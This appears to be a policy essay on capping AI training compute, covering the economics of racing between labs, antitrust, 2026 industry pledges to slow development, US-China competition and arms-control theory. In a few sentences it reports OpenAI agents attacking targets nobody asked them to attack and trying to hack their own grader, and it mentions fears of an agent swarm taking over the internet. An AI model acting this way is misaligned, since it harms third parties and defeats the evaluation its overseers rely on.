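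Commercial providers already have many of the tools for supervising inference. They identify customers, count tokens, limit the rate of requests and can cut off access. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari lists 20 methods and finds that 15 have some basis in current products. But having the underlying technology does not make enforcement reliable, and none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not.

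### Extending the limit to existing services

Governments could cover much of what a training cap misses by limiting more than training, but each added limit would affect something people already use or expect to keep.

| Extension | Gains it would restrict | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Count all post-training, including generated attempts | Reinforcement learning and distillation | Many updates to current models |
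| Set a lower threshold for reasoning models | Part of the gain from longer reasoning | New reasoning models of modest size |
| Limit inference per task at commercial providers | Longer reasoning and intensive use of agents | Slow, expensive answers that customers already buy |
| Limit all AI hardware | Every gain that needs many chips | Capacity for ordinary AI services |
| Restrict research and software | New architectures and better agents | Freedom to publish and to write ordinary programs |

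A limit on hardware would affect far more than frontier research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research, and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, who paid $4.5 billion for the service. If a rule halved the compute available for customers, and sales fell in proportion, customers would lose more than $2 billion worth of services from that one company. Anthropic would probably drop the least valuable uses first, so the actual loss might be smaller, but its size wouldn't depend on how much the next training run could achieve.

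According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is owned or used by organisations other than the leading AI companies. A general ceiling on compute would restrict these organisations too, even if none of them had ever planned a large training run.

A limit on very long reasoning would be more selective, since it would allow ordinary conversations but require approval for a task that took thousands of times the usual compute. But companies already sell slow, expensive reasoning, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2, and its customers presumably benefit from it. Regulators would also need to distinguish one very long task from many short ones, which would mean looking more closely at what customers do.

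Widening a cap is likely to get harder over time. *The Closing Window* predicts that restraint will become more difficult politically as businesses, armed forces and individuals come to depend on AI. A government that began by capping only training, planning to extend the cap if progress came from other sources, might have to restrict AI services just when longer reasoning and better software had made them most valuable.

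## Why AI companies resist limits when returns fall

An AI company may resist a compute cap even if it expects little from its next large training run. Skipping the run could save it billions of dollars, but even a slightly better model can win customers from rivals.

### A race that leaves both companies poorer

Suppose two companies with equally good models split a market worth $100 billion a year. A new training run costs $5 billion and makes a model slightly better. If only one company does the run, it takes 60% of the market. These invented figures give the following results, in billions of dollars after paying for any run:

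| | B skips the run | B does the run |
|---|---|---|
| A skips the run | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 55 |
| A does the run | A 55, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

A is $5 billion better off doing the run whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both do it, the market splits evenly again, and each has $45 billion instead of $50 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A cap that bound both companies would save each of them $5 billion.

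The example assumes that better models don't enlarge the market. If the two runs attracted enough new customers to expand the market to $130 billion, each company would have $60 billion left after paying for its run, and both would rather race than accept a cap. Both benefit from a cap only if the two runs together add less than $10 billion to the market. A plateau makes that more likely, so this part of the plateau argument is sound.

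If returns fall far enough, though, the companies stop racing even without a cap. When the better model would take only 54% of the market, a training run brings in an extra $4 billion and costs $5 billion, so neither company would do it. A cap helps the companies only when a run adds little to the total market but still moves enough customers from one company to the other to cover its cost.

Customers seem to respond to modest differences between models. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes this partly to a period when its models did less well against its rivals'. He also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from the models.

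### Why companies might still refuse a cap

Hardware commitments are the best documented obstacle to limits. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a conference in December 2025 that companies must decide years ahead how much computing capacity they will need, and that one that overestimates could go bankrupt. If returns fell, companies would therefore still owe money for chips they had ordered expecting growth.

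Anthropic's computing obligations became public in October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts Anthropic's computing agreements at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. Mowshowitz's total is roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month under one set of deals once all the capacity is available.

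Commitments like these reduce what a company saves by skipping a run. If $4 billion of the $5 billion run in the example is rent that the company owes anyway, skipping the run saves only $1 billion, so a mutual cap is worth a fifth of what it was. The reward for being the only company to break the cap rises from $5 billion to $9 billion.

This is less of a problem under a cap on training, which would let the company use the spare chips to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much people use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its liquidity. A company in that position would be hurt much more by a limit on running models than by a limit on training them.

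Investors give AI companies another reason to resist limits. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has told investors it could sell into a market worth $30 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* observes that AI companies' valuations depend on the technology continuing to spread. An executive who supported a cap because larger training runs had stopped working would be telling shareholders that future growth had to come from something else. No leading company has done this, so the effect on its share price is unknown.

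Share prices in 2026 don't show how investors would react to a slowdown when returns are falling, because the executives who called for one said that AI was improving too fast. AI shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day in November when he announced that the company was delaying a training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that funds that track MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

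A company may also hope that its next run will reveal a new method. If both companies in the example are equally likely to find one, their chances cancel out and they still gain from a cap. But suppose each believes that its own run has a 15% chance of a discovery that would win it 90% of the market, and that its rival has no such chance. When both do the run, each expects sales of

0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 90 = 56

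or $51 billion after paying for the run. That is more than the $50 billion it would have under a cap, so both refuse, even though they can't both be right. There is evidence of the hope, if not of the overconfidence. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI develop better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

Fear of new entrants and fear of precedent are plausible motives, but both are conjecture. If a third company outside the cap did the run and took 20% of the market, the two that had signed would each lose $10 billion in sales to save $5 billion. A cap has to cover more companies as more of them can afford a large run. Anthropic's position in the S-1 that pacing has to apply to the whole industry is at least consistent with a fear of new entrants.

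A company might oppose a cap that would cost it little because the government could later use the same licences and inspectors to enforce one that would cost it a lot. Anthropic listed "sweeping regulatory responses" among the risks to its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, but it was describing what might follow a safety incident.

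### The antitrust problem

Even companies that wanted a mutual cap might break the law by agreeing on one. The law firm Holland & Knight analysed this problem in October 2026, after Amodei's first essay. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and the Supreme Court interprets this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

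Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without examining their actual effect on the market. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, usually when the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration.

A court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output, because competitors would be limiting the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict production. Companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better legal position than companies that promise each other to slow down. A statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

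A plateau doesn't solve this problem. If a court finds the cap illegal per se, the size of the improvement customers lost won't matter. Under the rule of reason, a small loss to customers would help the companies, but they would also find it harder to argue that the forbidden model was dangerous. The $5 billion that each company saves in the example is the kind of gain that makes an agreement between competitors look like a cartel.

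A cap imposed by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with each other. Amodei suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Companies can also act alone, as some did in the autumn of 2026.

### The first call to slow down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes AI models more capable. One reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over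 the internet.

Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its pledge to pause, committed only to giving evaluators that access. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

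His reason for not asking for this earlier conflicts with the plateau argument, because he thought the case for slowing down had grown stronger as AI improved. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to be worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

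Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier development, and promised to have evaluators at OpenAI too. Two days later, he said companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before giving the public assurances, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic*. He said OpenAI now made explicit safety assessments before any training run it expected to raise capabilities significantly, and that progress would continue but should be slower than it could be.

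Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk's reply nor Altman's amounted to full support for the plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company could do that without giving up any training runs.

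Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would endanger America's lead over China.

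Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the proposal's timing to the recent hacks, public alarm after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning, and Anthropic and OpenAI's lead over everybody else. That lead fits the two-company example, since an agreement is easier to reach when only two companies matter, but it also makes the proposal look convenient for them. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Critics more generally argue that pacing protects the companies already ahead.

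### From the accord to the delayed run

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). A company could adopt all three and still train the largest model it could afford, which may be why Zuckerberg was able to sign.

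OpenAI gave up more that month when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic first disclosed in its S-1 on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect the model against theft. The company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

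Amodei presented the delay differently on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

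Tech Trenches is sceptical of this because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and because the products that bring in revenue still came out on schedule, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But it accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation based on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Pacing the frontier would block companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. This conditional halt would depend on what a model can do, not on how much compute went into it.

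The new speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help make later ones more capable, according to La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts work on alignment, security and safety.

The wait would set research back by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model made research twice as fast, a 90-day wait would set the work back by 45 days. If it made research only 10% faster, the setback would be about eight days. On a plateau, where each model is hardly better than the last, companies would lose almost nothing by accepting this rule. The rule would also do almost nothing for safety, unless a model turned out to be much better than its developer expected.

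### A full pause, and OpenAI's reply

Amodei still rejects stopping AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. A plateau would weaken the first two arguments as objections to a cap on training, but much less as objections to a halt to all AI development.

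Mowshowitz, in a second thezvi post, asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show how much his position rests on doubts about what rivals would do, and how much on a belief that progress is worth the risk. If he would still refuse, no treaty could satisfy him, however well governments verified it. Mowshowitz also reports that evaluators have not yet received the full employee-like access that the companies promised in September.

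OpenAI replied within hours. In a post summarised by People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Unlike Amodei, Altman and Brockman did not propose a law. They wanted common standards partly so that a careful company would not fall behind a careless one, which is the problem in the two-company example.

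They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the loss in the scaling law, so Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a perplexity of about 6.0 for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and 5.9 for one trained with 10²⁷.

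A limit based on perplexity alone would work poorly if pretraining plateaued. Perplexity would hardly change, so developers would never reach the next threshold, even though longer reasoning and better agent software could keep making AI more capable. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the effectiveness of its limits would depend heavily on those evaluations.

### Why low returns don't explain the restraint of 2026

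Amodei gave rapid progress and a safety incident as his reasons for slowing down. Public evidence supports his claim of rapid progress. Epoch's capability index showed no slowdown by September. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI's help with the work.

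A company that says it is pausing for safety may have less principled motives. If Anthropic had found that its next pretraining run would achieve little, it could have postponed the run to look responsible while giving up little. Outsiders know too little about recent returns to pretraining to rule this out. But Anthropic had told investors that its future depended on developing better models quickly, and warned them that safety measures might make it fall behind. OpenAI paused other work as well as pretraining, after its agents had attacked another company. Fear of more incidents explains these decisions better than disappointment with scaling does.

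A plateau could still make companies more willing to accept limits. The events of 2026 didn't test this, because there was no plateau that year. The steps companies took were also much smaller than a binding cap. A company can reverse a six-week delay or end a 14-day wait whenever it likes, and it keeps its customers in the meantime. In the two-company example, by contrast, a company saves because it knows its rival is bound too.

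A plateau would remove one of Amodei's reasons, because AI would no longer be advancing faster than people's efforts to control it. The other could remain, since existing models can still cause serious incidents. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that an incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and regulation on the whole industry. That gives each company a reason to want its rivals restrained, even if their next models would be no better. But it is a stronger reason to support rules on how companies test and supervise AI agents than to cap training runs that nobody expects to achieve much.

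## Who gains and who loses when compute is frozen

Some people who worry about the fairness of compute limits say that a cap locks in whoever is already ahead, while others say that it lets everyone else catch up. Either can be true, depending on how the limit is designed.

Suppose a leading company's largest run used 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower's used 10²⁵, and methods improve threefold a year for both. The follower is then 2.1 years behind, according to the catch-up formula given earlier.

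If every training run is capped at 10²⁶ FLOP, a leader already at the cap can't use more compute per run, but a follower below it can. The follower closes the gap in training compute once it can pay for a run at the cap.

Freezing existing hardware shares has the opposite effect, because each company keeps the chips it has. If the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower and both use them in the same way, the follower stays 2.1 years behind for as long as the freeze lasts.

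Who gains and who loses under licensing depends on what compliance costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If every developer had to spend that much on evaluation, the $200 million a year would be 0.4% of annual sales for a company that sells $50 billion of AI, and twice the annual sales of a company that sells $100 million.

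A ceiling that applies equally to everyone can also protect the leader if the leader has already done larger runs than it allows. Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the leader would keep its 10²⁶ FLOP model, and a newcomer would need 4.2 years to match it legally. But a low ceiling also lets more companies compete to build new models, because the largest allowed run costs less. At the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $1 billion and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $10 million.

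### Why the gap opens and then closes

Leaders may lose their edge even without a cap. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. The two start level. After t years, the gap between their prediction errors is

gap = K × [(m × h)^(−αt) − (m × h × b)^(−αt)]

- K is the reducible error at the start, about 0.85 with the scaling-law coefficients given earlier.
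- m is the yearly gain from better methods, 2.8-fold.
- h is the yearly gain in operations per dollar from better chips, 1.4-fold.
- b is the yearly growth of the leader's budget, 3.57-fold.
- α is the exponent of the scaling law, 0.155.

The first term in the brackets gives the meek developer's error and the second gives the leader's.

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's error | Leader's error | Gap |
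|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap between the leader and the meek developer widens at first because the leader's extra spending removes a lot of error. It peaks after about 3.3 years. By then the leader has so little reducible error left that even a much larger budget removes hardly any. The meek developer still has plenty to remove and benefits from the same new methods and cheaper chips.

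The result depends on that shared progress. If leaders kept their methods secret and chips stopped getting cheaper, m × h would be 1, the meek developer would never improve, and the gap would keep widening towards 0.85.

Followers don't catch up any sooner with a lower exponent either. With an older estimate of 0.057 and the same starting error, the gap after three years is about a third smaller, but it keeps growing for roughly a decade and reaches the same peak. So leaders lose their edge quickly if they are near the floor of the curve, but slowly if the whole curve is shallow.

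The leader also keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence for people who only want to run a model, because by the estimates they use, the cost of running one falls at least ninefold a year.

They are unsure whether any of this applies to reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Their formula assumes that every model is learning to predict the same body of human text, but these methods can teach a model things that the text doesn't contain. In competitive games, where a tiny improvement can decide who wins, a player with ever more compute might keep increasing its lead, at least until it approached perfect play. This caveat is serious because post-training has supplied much of the recent progress.

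The data are also sparse. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had come very close to the best at any price on MMLU-Pro, but that comparison fixes the price of running a model rather than its training budget. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute, and they call the result inconclusive. The gap appeared to be constant or growing, and its largest value, in 2023–2024, didn't fit their forecast.

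### What flat returns do to each design

Gundlach and colleagues also modeled a case where the leader's budget stops growing after five years, and found that this made little difference to the gap. By their formula, the gap in year 10 falls from 0.088 to 0.064. An equal cap would therefore take little from the leader if what matters is how much better its model is. But the cap halves the leader's head start, from 9.3 years to 4.7. The head start is the time a meek developer would need to reach the leader's current level. A company selling a chatbot may care mostly about quality, while an army may care more about the head start.

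On a true plateau, the leader loses nothing from a compute ceiling. Suppose nothing improves a model beyond the level of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run, and a follower is at 10²⁵. If the follower's compute budget grows as fast as the leader's did in the example, it catches up in about ten months. A ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't change that date, and it only rules out larger runs, which wouldn't produce a better model.

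A freeze of hardware shares does delay the date when the follower catches up. The follower can't buy more chips or replace old ones with better ones, so it has to rely on methods alone, and catching up takes 27 months. Meanwhile, the leader keeps an edge it was about to lose. When returns are flat, the leader therefore gives up little under an equal ceiling, but it also has a selfish reason to prefer a freeze.

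One argument for keeping that edge is the "governance window" that Gundlach and colleagues describe, in which only a few organisations have the strongest models. Regulators can concentrate on those organisations, which can develop safety procedures before everyone has such models. But the window also lets a small group accumulate power.

### What a training cap leaves to the leaders

Even a ceiling that treats every new run equally leaves the leaders with several advantages:

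- **Existing models.** The leader can go on selling a model that a newcomer may need years to equal, or may not legally be able to train at all.
- **Customers.** A business that has built its software around one company's model has to rewrite and retest that software before it can switch. A rival with an equally good model may have to offer a discount.
- **Data.** Customers' requests and complaints show a developer where its model fails. With the size of runs fixed, better data is one of the main ways left to improve.
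- **Talent.** Researchers who have trained the largest models know which ideas failed, and much of that knowledge never appears in papers.
- **Inference hardware.** A company with more chips can let its models reason for longer, serve more people and test more ideas, all without exceeding a cap on single runs.

On a plateau, an equal cap on training may therefore produce equal models and very unequal services.

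### The charge that pacing is a cartel

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's call to pace the frontier favors incumbents, because rules that Anthropic can afford would "strangle new companies in the cradle". It suspects the real target may be open models, which anyone can download and run, although Amodei doesn't mention them. It also points out that companies lose money on training, and that pacing would let them spend less without fear that a competitor would overtake them.

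During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and tailored his plan to firms with at least 50 employees. The American Conservative compares that threshold to today's definition of a frontier company. It also compares Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver to the cartels of the New Deal. Railway cartels lobbied for published rates because publication exposed any member that secretly undercut the others. Outside evaluators could likewise expose an AI company that broke an agreement to slow down.

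Amodei expected accusations of regulatory capture, and one sentence in his essay makes them easier to make. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A competitor that is behind could reasonably read that as a promise that the current ranking won't change.

According to a Chinese report carried by Ifeng (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks responded that if OpenAI and Anthropic really believe their models are dangerous, they can slow down by themselves. But a company that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals, as in the two-company example, so wanting a common rule doesn't prove bad faith.

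The best reply to the cartel charge is that an equal ceiling protects incumbents poorly. Incumbents do the largest runs, so they reach the ceiling first, and smaller companies can keep growing until they catch up. A cartel would want a limit that held back its smaller rivals instead. Lawmakers can also exempt developers far below the frontier from the cost of evaluators. Swope's threshold shows that exempting small firms doesn't prevent a cartel among large ones, but his plan was meant to keep prices up, and companies under a compute ceiling could still undercut each other.

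This reply doesn't work for expensive licences, a freeze of hardware shares, or a low ceiling that exempts existing models. A plateau strengthens the charge against those designs. If money no longer buys a lasting lead in capability, a rule that keeps others out may be the only lasting advantage available. Incumbents also save on training under every design, as the two-company example showed, so they may favour a cap for selfish reasons even when it helps their rivals.

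The American Conservative adds a practical reason to keep open models available. After OpenAI's agents attacked it, Hugging Face couldn't use Claude to analyse the attack because of Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity requests. It used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead.

### How a cap looks from Washington

States face the same choice of designs, but they have more at stake than market share. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) says the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years.

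An equal ceiling on each run would prevent the United States from using those chips for larger runs than China's, since China could still concentrate its smaller stock on one run at the ceiling. The United States would keep its advantage in experiments and in running models at scale. A freeze of hardware shares would preserve the tenfold ratio, so a U.S. government that shares President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" would obviously prefer the freeze to the ceiling.

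American policy already tries to limit China's share of compute without limiting America's. In May 2026, Anthropic urged policymakers to tighten chip controls on Chinese labs so that democracies could have a "commanding lead" by 2028. The Decoder describes the lead Anthropic hoped for as 12 to 24 months.

In his September essay, Amodei combined this policy with the call to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He also said global pacing would require China's cooperation.

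### How Beijing answered

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run Global Times more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that aimed to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). The "playbook" remark comes from the newspaper's editorial, though Alberto attributes it to Xi Jinping.

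Both replies object to a plan in which the follower is expected to cooperate while the leader tries to keep it behind, not to limits on AI as such. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised this problem with ABC News, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten political security and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. In June, the Foreign Ministry had asked for a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development", China Daily (2026) reported. An equal ceiling on compute fits that request much better than freezing each country's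 share, although no Chinese official quoted here has endorsed either.

China also has ways to resist. NDTV notes that China could restrict exports of rare earths, which are essential for missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on Chinese components. China has also avoided buying some of the chips that Washington was willing to sell, to develop its own industry. Because it is spending heavily to escape a foreign limit on its hardware, it is unlikely to sign a treaty that makes the limit permanent.

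### How far behind the followers are

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. The best-known open models, including Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, so that gap also roughly indicates how far open models lag behind closed American ones.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they couldn't benefit from following them closely. Chinese laboratories can train on the output of American models, copy methods that others have already proved, and buy similar training tasks more cheaply.

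If followers depend this much on the leader, they also slow down when it does. Suppose American companies finish their models on time but hold each one back for six months. Chinese laboratories then wait six more months for new models to learn from, so the true gap may not shrink. ChinaTalk expects delays like this to preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it.

According to ChinaTalk, restricting American compute would reduce the US lead over China but probably not eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten's conversion of compute advantage into time shows why the loss could be modest. Halving American compute would cut the advantage from tenfold to fivefold, a 30% loss on a logarithmic scale, or about four to seven months of a one-to-two-year lead. But four to seven months is most or all of the lead implied by China's present lag, so the loss would be modest only if China slowed down as well.

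ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first getting China to agree, which weakens the usual objection that China would carry on. A plateau would make following closely less valuable, because followers would soon have little left to copy. China would catch up whether or not the United States capped its training runs, and America's remaining advantage would be its chips.

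Countries outside the US-China contest have the most to lose from a freeze of hardware shares. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) warns that these countries could have less influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race between themselves. NDTV reports that the Chinese company Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, and that Washington has scrambled to make a counteroffer. Egypt could accept either offer under an equal ceiling on training runs, but a freeze would rule out both and force it to rent computing power from countries that had bought their chips before the freeze.

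## Arms control after a weapon has lost value

Supporters of the plateau argument can appeal to the common view that states give up weapons they no longer much need. If that is how arms treaties usually come about, a plateau would be a good time to negotiate a compute cap. But falling returns from scaling matter less if states have mostly limited weapons they still valued, and something else has to explain why they agreed.

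Testing this view requires knowing how much governments valued a weapon when they agreed to limit it. Later events are a poor guide to that. Aircraft carriers made battleships look obsolete in the 1940s, but that can't explain why governments limited battleships in 1922.

### Why a treaty might come only when it is not needed

The strategist Colin Gray thought arms control had never worked and never could. According to the publisher's description of *House of Cards*, Gray argues that the more motivated nations are to fight one another, the less interest they have in significant limits on arms. He calls this the arms control paradox. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, recalls that Gray often said arms control works best when needed least. For example, the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France, but it doesn't need one.

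Gray's paradox is about hostility between states, which can vary independently of how much they value a weapon. But the plateau argument faces a similar problem, because as a training run becomes less valuable, banning it becomes easier but also changes less.

Gray also held that arms agreements merely reflect the state of international relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits several treaties with making East-West competition more stable and predictable, which suggests that agreements can also influence relations. But roughly as Gray would have expected, governments had abandoned most of those treaties by 2023, and Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of another, New START, a year after invading Ukraine.

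Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that whether states want to limit a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk of instability. The feasibility of a limit depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can follow it in practice, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many states have to agree.

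In this account, whether states give up a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but states keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. States sometimes give up useful weapons too. Gas would still be useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most states have given it up because they fear retaliation and think the suffering outweighs the advantage.

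### When inspection is the obstacle

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states arm when they could negotiate the same outcome and save the money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain it, because a state can let its rival carry out inspections.

In their model, state B might arm in secret and state A might respond. A deal without inspections can hold if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k

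- k is what B pays for one period of secret arming.
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period.
- G is what B gains from success, compared with being caught and punished.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict.
- δ is slightly below 1 and discounts the next period.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating.

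As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1, G is 60 and S is 20, and ignore δ. The temptation is 5, so A has to detect about 17% of attempts in each period. If the weapon loses half its value, so that G falls to 30 and S to 10, A needs to detect only 11%. If G falls to 10, the temptation is zero and B has no reason to arm, with or without a treaty. A loss of value can therefore first make a treaty easier to monitor and then make it unnecessary.

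If A can't see enough from outside, B has to admit inspectors, and the inspectors may learn things that help A attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. If it is severe, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy A is unsafe for B.

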